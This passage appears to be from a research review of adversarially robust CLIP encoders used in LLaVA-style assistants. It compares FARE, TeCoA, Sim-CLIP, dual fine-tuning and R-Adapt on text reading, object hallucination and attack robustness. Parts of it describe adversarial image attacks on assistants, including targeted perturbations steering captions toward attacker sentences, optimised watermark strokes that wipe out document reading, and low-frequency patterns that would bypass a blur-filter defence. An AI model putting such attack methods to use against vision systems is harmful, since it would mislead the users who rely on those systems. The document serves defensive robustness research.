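The other two groups got similar results at 4/255. Wang and colleagues measured 10.2 for FARE⁴ and 10.5 for TeCoA⁴, and Malik and colleagues measured 9.7 for FARE⁴. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues' scores fall to 4.2 for FARE and 5.1 for TeCoA.

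### Do robust encoders filter out the letters?

Letters depend on fine detail, and the first layer of a FARE encoder weakens fine patterns. To imitate this effect, Nie and colleagues put a blurring filter in front of standard CLIP, and its formula shows what such a filter does to text. It multiplies a pattern that repeats $D$ times across the picture by

$$e^{-D^2/(2\cdot 40^2)}$$

A capital E that is 7 pixels tall in a 224 × 224 picture has three bars spaced 3 pixels apart. That spacing would repeat about 75 times across the picture, so the filter keeps only 17% of the bars' contrast. If the letter is three times as large, the bars are 9 pixels apart and the filter keeps 82%. Small print therefore almost disappears, while a large sign remains legible. This fits the finding of Jia and colleagues that robust encoders still react to misleading labels on objects, which are usually large.

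Nobody seems to have measured TextVQA accuracy with this filter in front of LLaVA's standard encoder. Nie and colleagues tested the filter alone on four image datasets, none of which tested reading. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.3% on Caltech256's objects and from 90.8% to 85.8% on photographs of food. If TextVQA accuracy fell by 20% or more with the filter alone, lost detail would explain most of the damage to reading.

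Malik and colleagues found that blurring COCO images hurt LLaVA's captions more with FARE⁴ than with standard CLIP. This is some evidence that FARE⁴ doesn't simply filter out fine detail, because an encoder that did should suffer less from blur. They applied each kind of damage at five levels of severity and measured how much of its caption score LLaVA lost between the mildest and the worst. With out-of-focus blur, it lost 27% with standard CLIP and 61% with FARE⁴. With reduced contrast, it lost 31% and 94%. LLaVA lost less with FARE⁴ than with standard CLIP for only two of the 15 kinds of damage. These were JPEG compression, which mainly removes fine detail (8% against 11%), and elastic distortion (33% against 34%).

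The contrast result suggests that FARE⁴ has trouble with faint patterns as well as fine ones, as expected of an encoder trained to ignore changes of a few steps in pixel value. Pale grey lettering might therefore be as hard for it to read as tiny lettering. A test with computer-generated words in several sizes and contrasts would separate the two effects, which are mixed together in TextVQA's photographs.

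Most text has enough contrast that the radius itself isn't the problem, though. If a photograph 1,024 pixels wide shows black letters on a white background, with strokes 2 pixels wide, the strokes still differ from the background by about 110 steps after the software shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels. An attacker who may change each value by 4 steps can't erase or fake them, so an encoder could in principle resist these attacks and still read the letters. ΔCLIP, a larger encoder with adversarial training on web-scale data, comes close to standard CLIP on TextVQA, which suggests that this is possible in practice too.

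### Has the encoder forgotten how to read?

Another explanation is that fine-tuning on ImageNet does little to preserve the encoder's reading ability. ImageNet has a few classes with text in them, such as menus, street signs and comic books, but TeCoA only requires the encoder to tell these classes apart, which it can do without reading the text.

The best evidence that training on ImageNet doesn't teach an encoder to read comes from an encoder that had no adversarial training. Malik and colleagues built a LLaVA around an image classifier, a ViT-L/14 like LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder. The classifier was trained on labels instead of web captions, first on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and then on ImageNet itself. With this encoder, LLaVA scored 106.5 on COCO captioning, 16% below the 126.5 it scored with CLIP. On TextVQA it scored 11.2, 75% below the 44.1 it scored with CLIP. An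 encoder can therefore learn enough from ImageNet to describe photographs fairly well and still be almost unable to read.

This shows that CLIP's reading ability comes from its web data. It doesn't show that two epochs of fine-tuning are enough to destroy that ability, because the classifier never learned to read, while a FARE or TeCoA encoder starts with CLIP's ability.

FARE trains the encoder to match the original encoder's output, which should preserve reading better than TeCoA's training on class names. FARE loses less performance than TeCoA, but its advantage is no greater on TextVQA than on captions, so there is no sign that it protects text in particular. This may be because FARE matches only the class token, which may contain little about a few small words in a corner of the image. Schlarmann and colleagues found no improvement from a loss over all the tokens, but they don't say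 whether they tested it on reading.

An encoder's training data affects how well it does on related tasks. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) found that the original CLIP did poorly on charts and that fine-tuned versions did better. A similar experiment on robust encoders would be easy to run because FARE needs no labels. A developer could replace part of ImageNet with pictures of signs, pages and charts, keeping the perturbation radius and the number of pictures the same. A second run with the same number of varied web photographs without text would show whether any gain came from the text or from greater variety. If the text-rich pictures restored most of the lost TextVQA score, forgetting would be the main cause of the loss.

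### Too few pixels per letter?

Letters 40 pixels tall in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide shrink to 13 pixels at LLaVA-1.5's input size and to 9 pixels at the 224 × 224 used to train the robust encoders. In both cases a letter is shorter than a single patch.

Resolution affects reading. Wang and colleagues' two scores for standard CLIP differ by 9.1 points, or 25%, while the same change of encoder raised the VQAv2 score by only 7%. About 1 of the 9.1 points probably comes from some other difference in the evaluation, because their scores for FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ were each 0.9 points higher in the second set of tests. *OCRBench v2* (2025), a benchmark for reading and locating text, also reports a 4.1% gain when the input size rises from 448 to 896 pixels.

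But low resolution alone can't explain why robust encoders read worse than a standard encoder at the same resolution, as they do in Wang and colleagues' first comparison (26.2 against 37.0 for the standard encoder). It does explain why the loss looks larger in their second comparison. Putting the released FARE⁴ into LLaVA-1.5 lowers the score by 19 points, of which about 8 come from the lower resolution and the other 11 from the robust training.

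Low input resolution may still make the robust encoder's problem worse. If it needs larger letters than a standard encoder does, more of the text in a small image will be too small for it to recognise. One could test this by fine-tuning FARE at 224, 336 and 448 pixels and comparing each version with a standard encoder of the same input size.

A quicker test would be to crop each TextVQA image to the region containing the answer and enlarge it. If FARE⁴ then read nearly as well as standard CLIP, it would still be able to recognise letters and would only need them to be larger. If a large gap remained, forgetting would be the better explanation. The evidence so far favours a mixture of forgetting and lost detail, but no experiment has separated them.

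### Documents and charts

There seem to be no published tests of TeCoA or FARE encoders on documents, charts or dedicated OCR benchmarks. TextVQA is a poor substitute because its questions are mostly about a few words in a photograph. *Focus-then-Context* describes DocVQA as having 50,000 questions on 12,767 document images. ChartQA requires reading values from charts and doing arithmetic with them, and OCRBench combines 29 datasets that include handwriting and formulas.

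The loss on tables and charts could be larger than on TextVQA. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested assistants on text images with added blur, snow and similar damage, and found that structured content was much more fragile than other text. If a robust encoder loses the kind of detail that blur removes, tables and charts would probably suffer most. This is only a guess, because the study didn't include adversarially trained encoders.

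LLaVA-1.5 would be a poor choice for measuring how much a robust encoder harms text reading. Its input images are 336 pixels wide, so a printed line of 80 characters leaves about 4 pixels per character, which is too few even for standard CLIP. A robust encoder couldn't do much worse on such text, so a small measured loss would be uninformative.

*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) uses a better design, attaching different frozen encoders to the same small language model with the same training data and settings. With a standard 86-million-parameter CLIP encoder, the system scored 20.1 on DocVQA, 22.2 on ChartQA and 10.6 on OCRBench. With OpenVision, an encoder of almost the same size, it scored 63.3, 58.3 and 52.9. Input resolution also varied between the encoders, so differences in their training don't fully explain the gap. Adding robust encoders to a comparison like this, each paired with the standard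 encoder it came from, would directly measure how much robustness hurts performance on documents.

Current assistants have much more reading ability to lose than LLaVA-1.5 did, and attacks can already remove much of it. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) tested two newer models, from the Qwen and InternVL families. They scored 76.3% and 70.9% on TextVQA with an ordinary watermark over the picture, but 30.7% and 21.6% when the attack optimised the pixels inside the watermark's strokes. On DocVQA, Qwen's score fell from 0.91 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although people judged the attacked documents fully readable in about 98% of ratings. TeCoA and FARE train against small changes to the image rather than visible watermarks, so it is unclear how much their encoders would help against this attack.

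A developer who needs both robustness and reading could keep the robust encoder and give the assistant the output of a separate OCR program, as the hinted versions of TextVQA do. But adding this output to the prompt helped little in *OCRBench v2*, apparently because the questions test much more than recognising words. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* found that systems combining an OCR program with a language model depend heavily on how well the program extracts the text. The OCR program is also usually a neural network, so an attacker could target it instead.

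## Does the assistant hallucinate more?

On the usual test, LLaVA gives more wrong answers about which objects are in an ordinary picture with every robust encoder. It seems mostly to overlook objects that are there, although the word "hallucinate" suggests seeing objects that aren't. The best available figures on this come from a single study and have to be calculated from its results.

POPE measures object hallucination with yes-or-no questions about whether a named object appears in a COCO photograph. Schlarmann and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5 7B after replacing the model's vision encoder with robust drop-in versions. The table gives the F1 scores.

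| Encoder | Random set | Popular set | Adversarial set | Mean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 85.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 84.5 | – |
| FARE² | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 3.7 |
| FARE⁴ | 77.8 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| TeCoA² | 77.3 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 8.6 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 73.3 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 12.3 |

The losses are larger than they look, because an assistant that answered "yes" every time would score 66.7 if half the questions are about objects that are present, as is normal in POPE. TeCoA⁴ scores only 5.5 points more.

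The three sets differ in their absent objects. In the random set they are chosen at random, in the popular set they are common in COCO, and in the adversarial set they often appear alongside what the picture shows, such as a knife where there is a fork. "Adversarial" here refers to the choice of objects, and the pictures are unaltered. The adversarial set is the hardest for every encoder in the table, but the robust encoders don't lose noticeably more on it than on the other two. FARE⁴ loses 8.1 points on both the random and popular sets and 8.6 on the adversarial set. TeCoA⁴ loses 12.6 points on the random set, 12.1 on the popular set and 12.4 on the adversarial set.

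### Later measurements

Two other groups have repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The table shows the mean F1 over the three sets.

| Encoder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| FARE⁴ | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 72.2 | 75.0 | – |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | – | – | 74.3 |

The 2025 figures are from Wang and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are from Malik and colleagues. FARE⁴ loses 8.2, 8.1 and 9.3 points in the three tests. Sim-CLIP⁴ loses 12 points, so it does worse than FARE⁴ here, as it did on TextVQA.

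One row of the 2025 results looks wrong. It gives FARE⁴ 75.5 on the random set, 78.0 on the popular set and 79.9 on the adversarial set, which would make the hardest set the easiest. No other encoder in the two tables above shows that pattern. Swapping the first and last figures would give 79.9, 78.0 and 75.5, close to the 78.6, 77.2 and 75.4 that Malik and colleagues report. The swap would not change the mean.

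Wang and colleagues show an example in which LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴ misses two red traffic lights, and they suggest that the smaller images these encoders take might be the cause. Image size may matter for small objects like these, but it can't explain most of the loss, because Malik and colleagues trained their own FARE⁴ at 336 × 336 and found a loss of 9.3 points, the largest of the three groups.

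### Invented or overlooked?

The errors behind FARE⁴'s score of 76.3 could be mostly overlooked objects or mostly invented ones. An assistant that recognises 65% of the objects present and reports 5% of those absent scores about 76. One that recognises 81% of the objects present and reports 31% of those absent also scores about 76, but invents six times as many objects.

The papers nevertheless describe the results as the assistant inventing objects. Schlarmann and colleagues define hallucination as seeing objects that are not in the picture, and conclude from the F1 scores that TeCoA makes LLaVA hallucinate much more than FARE does. Wang and colleagues use a similar definition. None of the three papers reports the precision, recall and share of "yes" answers needed to test whether the assistant is inventing objects.

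Malik and colleagues do print accuracy as well as F1, and the two together are enough to recover the rest. If $A$ is the accuracy, the wrong answers of both kinds make up $1-A$ of all questions. F1 depends only on that share and on the share of questions that get a correct "yes", $T$, so

$$T = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

On the popular set, for example, FARE⁴ has an F1 of 0.772 and an accuracy of 0.806, which gives $T$ = 0.33. Of every 100 questions, the assistant answers about 81 correctly, 33 with "yes" and about 48 with "no". If 50 of the objects are present and 50 absent, it misses 17 of the present objects and reports 2 of the absent ones.

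The same calculation for all three sets gives these averages per 100 questions:

| Encoder | Present objects recognised | Present objects overlooked | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 40.4 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| FARE⁴ | 33.2 | 16.8 | 3.0 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 31.4 | 18.6 | 3.1 |

LLaVA makes about 50% more mistakes with FARE⁴ than with standard CLIP, and all of the increase comes from overlooked objects. The number of invented objects hardly changes, even on the adversarial set, where the assistant wrongly reports 8.4% of the absent objects as present with standard CLIP, 8.6% with FARE⁴ and 8.9% with Sim-CLIP⁴.

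The comparison between encoders doesn't depend on the half-and-half assumption, because a different mix of present and absent objects would change the last two columns by the same amount in every row. The table uses 78.90 for Sim-CLIP⁴'s accuracy on the popular set. Malik and colleagues print 78.00, which is probably a misprint, since it doesn't fit their own average, while 78.90 does. Using 78.00 would affect the comparison slightly. Sim-CLIP⁴ would then report 3.8 absent objects as present per 100 questions, still a small increase compared with the number of present objects it overlooks.

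There are two reasons for caution. The calculation covers FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ but not TeCoA, for which nobody has published an accuracy. It is also unclear whether Malik and colleagues retrained the rest of the assistant around each encoder before running POPE. A language model trained with a vague encoder may have learned to answer "no" when in doubt, and one given the same encoder without retraining may behave differently. Schlarmann and colleagues could settle this by counting the "yes" answers in their existing results.

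For now, the four printed examples are weak evidence that drop-in swaps behave the same way, since the two mistakes that only TeCoA⁴ makes in them are both omissions.

### Why a vaguer picture might lead to "no"

These errors probably occur because the language model combines the encoder's output with its learned priors about the scene. If the encoder supplies less information, the answers depend more on those priors.

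In an example from Wang and colleagues, a girl is riding a kick scooter, possibly in a park, and LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴ wrongly answers that there is a bench in the picture. They think the assistant associates the park with benches. Suppose that, from the park alone, the odds of a bench are 3 to 2, or 1.5. A clear view of the scene, with no bench visible, might divide the odds by 10, to 0.15, and the assistant would answer "no". A vague view might divide them by only 1.2, to 1.25, and the assistant would answer "yes".

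The same reasoning can also make the assistant miss an object that is there. Suppose the odds that a scene contains a traffic light are 1 to 4 before the assistant takes the picture into account, and the picture does contain one. Clear evidence that multiplies the odds by 20 raises them to 5 to 1, so the assistant answers "yes". Vague evidence that only doubles them raises them to 1 to 2, so it answers "no". A vaguer encoder should therefore make the assistant invent objects that fit the scene and overlook objects it has little reason to expect.

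Only the second effect appears in the results. If filling in from context were common, it should be clearest on POPE's adversarial set, where the absent objects are ones that usually appear in such scenes. The rate of invented objects there rises by only 0.2 points with FARE⁴, and the F1 losses after drop-in swaps are about the same on all three sets. Perhaps the language model defaults to "no" for any particular object, which would be sensible because most objects are absent from most pictures. Losing visual evidence would then mainly cause omissions, and the bench would be an exception.

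This explanation is an inference. The three papers measured scores, and the rise in overlooked objects can be calculated from one paper's scores, but none of them tested where the wrong answers come from. One test would be to ask LLaVA the POPE questions with a blank image. If the explanation is right, LLaVA's answers with a robust encoder should be closer to its blank-image answers than its answers with standard CLIP are.

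Unfamiliar input to the projector may also contribute. TeCoA² moves the class token of a clean picture much further from the original than FARE⁴ does, but their POPE scores differ by only 0.4 points. TeCoA² may lose points mostly because its vectors are unfamiliar to the rest of the assistant, while FARE⁴ may lose them mostly because its larger training radius removes more detail. If so, retraining the assistant should help TeCoA² more.

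### Captions and longer answers

When asked a yes-or-no question, the assistant can avoid inventing anything by answering "no" whenever it isn't sure. It can't do this when asked to describe a picture, and it may name the wrong object if it can't identify the right one. The clean captions from FARE⁴ contain several such errors, including a sled and a dog in place of a boat, and a mitten in place of a hat. In an example from Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with FARE⁴ describes a person on a bench in front of a sunset. Their own assistant, which uses a robustly pretrained encoder, describes the same picture as a woman on a surfboard in the ocean.

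If the assistant mistakes a boat for a sled, POPE would count the missed boat but not the invented sled. Asked whether there is a boat, the assistant would answer "no" and lose credit. It wouldn't be asked about a sled, because POPE's questions cover only objects in COCO's labels, which don't include sleds. The adversarial set doesn't help much, because it contains objects that often appear with boats, while the encoder confuses boats with objects that look like them. So the low rate of invented objects on POPE may not carry over to captions.

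The standard test for free text is CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption mentions against the objects people have labelled in the picture. None of these three papers reports CHAIR or any similar measure for a robust encoder, and all three test hallucination only with POPE. Running CHAIR would take little extra work, because each group has already generated thousands of COCO captions to compute CIDEr, and COCO has object labels for those pictures. CIDEr can't replace CHAIR, because a caption that leaves out a boat and one that calls it a sled can both score badly.

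### When a wrong answer counts as a safe one

Invented content can also make an assistant appear more secure, because a targeted attack counts as a failure whenever the assistant outputs anything but the attacker's sentence. An assistant that described every picture as "a photo" would have an attack success rate of zero. Wang and colleagues point out that this measure therefore favours models that refuse or give irrelevant answers.

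They therefore also scored the captions produced under attack. They tested each of the six target sentences from Schlarmann and colleagues on ten COCO pictures, and ran each attack for 5,000 steps. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and the average CIDEr score of the resulting captions.

| Encoder | Success, 4/255 | CIDEr, 4/255 | Success, 8/255 | CIDEr, 8/255 | Success, 16/255 | CIDEr, 16/255 |
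|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 0% | 65.2 | 0% | 54.5 | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 0% | 80.4 | 1.7% | 57.9 | 65.0% | 8.0 |

At 4/255, the attack success rate doesn't distinguish TeCoA⁴ from FARE⁴, but their caption scores differ by 15 points. Both scores are well below those on clean COCO pictures (94.0 and 106.8 respectively, in the same paper). The size of the drop is uncertain, because the attacked scores come from only 60 pictures and FARE⁴'s score ranges from 58 to 107 depending on the target sentence. Still, the attacks seem to damage captions even when they fail to produce the target sentence.

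At 8/255 the success rates are almost as low, but caption scores drop by roughly another 10 to 20 points. In one example, FARE⁴ turns a white duck on a sidewalk into a white sheep on a road. In another, the target sentence begins "Sell your stocks" and the picture shows a parked motorcycle. The assistant answers that "A Sellwood sign is on the side of the road". Part of the attacker's sentence seems to have reached the output, but the attack still counts as a failure. Some answers are unrelated to the picture. When Malik and colleagues attacked the surfboard picture at 8/255, LLaVA with FARE⁴ described a black cat on a table.

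At 16/255, four times the radius used to train either encoder, TeCoA⁴ looks much safer than FARE⁴. Wang and colleagues suggest that TeCoA gains this robustness by giving up helpfulness, and that it tends to produce output "without regard to the visual input". Their own figures don't support this very well. An assistant that ignored its pictures couldn't score 94 on clean ones, and at 16/255 TeCoA⁴ has better captions as well as a lower attack success rate. Part of the caption advantage is automatic, since a caption that repeats the attacker's sentence scores almost nothing. But the remaining captions still average about 30 with TeCoA⁴ and 22 with FARE⁴. At this radius, TeCoA⁴ seems to be more robust, and the concern about irrelevant answers applies to both encoders.

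## Can better fine-tuning narrow the gap?

Methods published since FARE mostly keep its basic recipe, a short round of adversarial training on an existing CLIP encoder. Each changes either the target the encoder must match, the text that guides the attack, the training images, or how much of the network may change. Few of them have published results inside an assistant, and those results show little or no recovery of clean performance, with one exception. That method's assistant test was unlikely to reveal a loss even if there was one.

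### Sim-CLIP, measured twice

Sim-CLIP trains an encoder to map a clean picture and its perturbed version to vectors that point the same way, without using a frozen copy of the original encoder as an anchor. Hossain and Imteaj used Sim-CLIP⁴ as a drop-in replacement for LLaVA's encoder and reported higher scores than FARE⁴ on all four of their tests. Malik and colleagues later retrained both encoders at LLaVA's usual image size with the developers' code, and found that FARE⁴ scored higher on five of six tests. The table gives scores on clean pictures.

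| Test | Standard CLIP, 2024 | FARE⁴, 2024 | Sim-CLIP⁴, 2024 | Standard CLIP, 2026 | FARE⁴, 2026 | Sim-CLIP⁴, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 121.9 | 119.4 | 122.3 | 121.3 | 108.7 | 106.8 |
| Flickr30k captions | 79.0 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 66.4 | 64.5 |
| VizWiz | 39.3 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| OKVQA | 57.3 | 53.5 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| VQAv2 | – | – | – | 75.5 | 67.1 | 65.1 |
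| TextVQA | – | – | – | 42.9 | 31.0 | 24.9 |

The two groups report similar scores for the standard assistant, except on VizWiz, so different prompts or samples can't explain much of their disagreement about the effect of adversarial training. In the 2024 results, Sim-CLIP⁴ matches or beats standard CLIP on every test, which would mean that robustness doesn't lower performance. But Hossain and Imteaj say in their discussion that standard CLIP does better on clean pictures than the fine-tuned encoders. Their FARE⁴ also loses far less on COCO than it does in other groups' tests. The 2026 scores are more believable, although a group that retrains a rival's method may not tune it as well as its developers did.

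Under attack, Sim-CLIP⁴ again does no better than FARE⁴ overall. At 4/255, Malik and colleagues measured average caption scores of 49.4 for Sim-CLIP⁴ and 55.0 for FARE⁴, and average question-answering accuracies of 28.0 and 30.9, respectively.

Sim-CLIP's lower clean scores may come from its loss, which doesn't use a frozen copy of the encoder to keep the output near the vectors that LLaVA's projector expects. This explanation works only if Malik and colleagues left the projector and language model unchanged, which their description doesn't make clear. If they retrained those parts, Sim-CLIP⁴ must have lost more of the image information, most visibly in text reading.

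One of the 2024 results does agree with later work. Hossain and Imteaj found average caption scores of 64.4 with TeCoA⁴ and 75.3 with FARE⁴ after targeted attacks at 4/255, close to the 65.2 and 80.4 in the ΔCLIP paper. Sim-CLIP⁴ scored 84.7 in the same test, so it may keep captions more accurate under this kind of attack.

### Caption supervision inside LLaVA

FARE uses no text, and TeCoA uses only class names. Dual adversarial fine-tuning, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, adds full captions to FARE's objective. For a perturbed picture $x'$ made from the clean picture $x$, the loss is

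$$L = \max\big(\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t^+)) + 0.2,\; 0\big) + 0.5\,\|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $t^+$ is the picture's own caption, and $t^-$ is the other caption in the batch closest to the perturbed picture. The first term is zero only when the picture's similarity to the right caption exceeds its similarity to the nearest wrong one by at least 0.2. If the similarities are 0.31 and 0.24, the gap is 0.07 and the term is 0.13, so training keeps widening the gap. The second term is FARE's.

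The method needs captioned images, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained on COCO instead of ImageNet. They also trained FARE on COCO, which makes the comparison fair. They then swapped each encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else.

| Test | FARE, clean | Dual, clean | FARE, attacked at 4/255 | Dual, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 107.8 | 105.3 | 45.2 | 48.1 |
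| Flickr30k captions | 57.7 | 56.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| VQAv2 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 33.0 | 34.5 |
| OKVQA | 55.9 | 55.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 |
| VizWiz | 42.6 | 42.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| TextVQA | 26.4 | 25.2 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The captions make the assistant slightly more robust on five of the six tests but slightly worse on clean pictures in all six. Text reading gets worse both under attack and on clean pictures, perhaps because few COCO captions mention the text on signs. On average over the four question-answering tests, the assistant gains 0.9 points under attack and loses 0.6 on clean pictures, so it beats the FARE assistant only if attackers have altered more than 40% of the pictures.

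Captions helped little without FARE's term. At 2/255, the average caption score under attack was 30.1 with the caption term alone, 39.2 with FARE's term alone and 41.5 with both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that captions beat class names, because replacing captions with class names lowered the three averages they track to 26.5, 26.3 and 25.9. These are the same averages they report elsewhere for PMG-AFT, an older method that combines TeCoA's class-name loss with a term that keeps outputs close to the original CLIP's. The class-name result may therefore be PMG-AFT's, in which case the two methods differ in more than their text.

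### Richer text and web pictures, tested in classification

Three other methods also use more text than TeCoA does, but their main experiments test the encoder on its own, in zero-shot classification. The table compares each method with the FARE encoder used as a baseline in its paper, at the training radius. Scores are comparable only within a row because the datasets and attacks differ.

| Method | Encoder, training pictures, radius | FARE, clean | Method, clean | FARE, attacked | Method, attacked |
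|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT | ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 4/255 | 50.3 | 51.6 | 22.4 | 25.8 |
| QT-AFT | ViT-L/14, ImageNet, 4/255 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| SAFT | ViT-B/32, Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 17.9 | 35.4 |
| SAFT | ViT-L/14, Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| AdvFLYP | ViT-B/32, a million web pairs (FARE: ImageNet), 1/255 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 21.0 | 37.7 |

**QT-AFT**, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adds a second term to FARE's loss that matches each perturbed picture to a detailed caption of about 50 words, written in advance by another model. The captions also guide the attack. On clean ImageNet pictures, the average similarity between a picture and its caption is 0.313. TeCoA's attack lowers it to 0.203, FARE's to 0.157, and QT-AFT's to 0.091. The encoder therefore trains on pictures that have lost more of what the caption describes, and has to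 recover it.

On the smaller encoder, the method beats FARE on both clean and attacked images. Text quality matters somewhat. With class names in place of captions, clean accuracy was 49.7% and robust accuracy 23.3%. Shuffling the words of each caption lowered clean and robust accuracy by nearly 2 points each, and removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points.

The result is more mixed on ViT-L/14, the encoder that LLaVA uses. QT-AFT scores 2.6 points higher than FARE on clean images but 0.9 lower under attack. One dataset, PCAM, accounts for the deficit. FARE scores 48.0% on it with and without an attack, and because PCAM has two classes, an encoder that gave nearly every tissue patch the same answer would score about the same. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads by 1.7 points on clean images and 0.8 under attack. FARE⁴ loses 12 points of clean accuracy in the tests of Schlarmann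 and colleagues, so a gain of 1.7 to 2.6 points would close between a seventh and a fifth of the gap, if the two sets of datasets are similar enough to compare.

**SAFT**, from *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, changes what the attack targets. TeCoA's attack pushes a picture away from one phrase, such as "a photo of a platypus", but may not push it away from a description such as "an animal like a beaver with a duck's bill". In a test on six kinds of animal, every attack lowered the picture's similarity to the single phrase, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to a set of richer descriptions. SAFT therefore attacks the average similarity to five descriptions of each class and trains the encoder to restore that average. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter checks them for relevance.

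On the small encoder, SAFT is about twice as robust as FARE but 3.4 points less accurate on clean pictures. On ViT-L/14, SAFT is better on both measures, but the results table has errors. On three datasets, the accuracy under attack equals the clean accuracy to the second decimal, which looks like a copying mistake. The 15 printed scores average 55.7, not the 53.5 the paper reports, so the reported average may have been calculated from the correct scores.

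A bigger problem is that SAFT builds on the loss from an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, which has conflicting robustness results. The SAFT paper reports 28.9% accuracy for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack, a strong standard combination of attacks. Xing and colleagues ran TGA-ZSR's released code on a similar set of datasets at the same radius and measured 0.07% under AutoAttack and 37.9% under a simpler attack. Such a large gap between the two attacks usually means that the defence makes the simple attack's search fail without making the model resistant. The SAFT paper reports 30.1% for SAFT under AutoAttack, and an independent run would show whether SAFT shares this weakness.

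**AdvFLYP**, a method by Xing and colleagues, trains the encoder to match perturbed web pictures to their own captions, as CLIP's original training did with clean ones. With two added penalties, it is much more robust than FARE at 1/255 and 3.6 points less accurate on clean pictures. One penalty compares the probabilities that the new and original encoders assign to the captions in a batch. It raised robust accuracy from 34.9% to 37.4% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The other keeps a perturbed picture's vector near the one the original encoder gives it, and near the new encoder's own vector for the clean picture. It raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5%, recovering 3.2 of the 7.8 points that AdvFLYP had lost without the penalties, and left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 35.0%.

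These gains might not carry over to an assistant. FARE⁴ and TeCoA² differ by only 1.1 points in clean classification accuracy, but when used in LLaVA, FARE⁴ scores 4.0 points higher on COCO captions and 4.5 higher on Flickr30k. All three methods train the class token to match text, which is what zero-shot classification tests, but LLaVA uses neither that token nor CLIP's text encoder.

### R-Adapt: keep the weights and change the entrance

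Nie and colleagues found that fine-tuned encoders gain most of their robustness in the first layers and lose accuracy on unfamiliar images in the deeper ones. R-Adapt, which is based on this finding, leaves all of standard CLIP's weights unchanged and intervenes in two places.

One change is the blurring filter in front of the encoder. The other is in the first block. Normally, the attention step there computes an output $h$ from the picture, and the block adds it to the vectors it received. R-Adapt replaces that output with

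$$\hat{h} = \alpha A + \beta h$$

where $A$, the "anchor", is a fixed array with one vector for each position in the picture. It is the same for every picture. With $\beta = 0$, the first attention step contributes nothing about the picture, which imitates the nearly constant output of this step in FARE and TeCoA encoders.

Nie and colleagues obtain the anchor in three ways:

- They show standard CLIP a blank white picture and record the output of its first attention step. This needs no training at all. Here they set $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = -0.8$, which subtracts part of the normal output.
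- They do the same with a FARE or TeCoA encoder and put the resulting anchor into standard CLIP, with $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0$.
- They start from the white-picture anchor and adjust it on 2,000 perturbed ImageNet pictures, so that the encoder classifies them correctly. This version, R-Adapt⁺, uses $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

The table shows average accuracy on 16 classification datasets, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

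| Encoder | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from standard CLIP | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 55.6 |
| R-Adapt⁺, anchor from 2,000 pictures | 67.0 | 57.2 |

R-Adapt⁺ scores 10.8 points higher than FARE on clean images and 4.4 points higher under attack, though FARE used 640 times as many training images. The clean gain would close four fifths of the gap between FARE and standard CLIP. R-Adapt⁺ also improves retrieval, ranking the correct Flickr30k caption first for 83.6% of images, 5.3 points more than FARE and 2.4 points less than standard CLIP.

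The clean figures are credible because R-Adapt changes little of the network, but losses are larger than average where texture matters. With the filter and the anchor together, accuracy falls by about 1 point on everyday objects and on scenes, but by 10.2 points on food photographs (from 90.8% to 80.6%) and by 8.6 points on satellite pictures (from 54.8% to 46.2%).

**The robust figures are much less certain.** The scores in this paper seem to come from an attack on standard CLIP, and the way the anchor was trained is another reason to suspect this. Adversarial training normally includes an inner attack on the current model, but the formula for R-Adapt⁺ has none. It adjusts the anchor on a given set of perturbed pictures. For Qwen3-VL, a newer assistant, Nie and colleagues say they first generated 2,000 pictures against its vision encoder and then trained the anchor on them. An anchor that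 undoes one batch of attacks on the undefended encoder may do little against an attack computed through both the filter and the anchor.

The filter keeps 97% of the contrast of a pattern that repeats ten times across the picture, so an attacker who knows about the filter can use low-frequency patterns instead of high-frequency ones. The anchor doesn't stop the perturbed patch vectors, and every later block has the same weights as standard CLIP, which attackers fool easily. Even in the published tests, R-Adapt⁺ does no better than FARE under plain projected gradient descent at 4/255 (53.5% against 53.7%).

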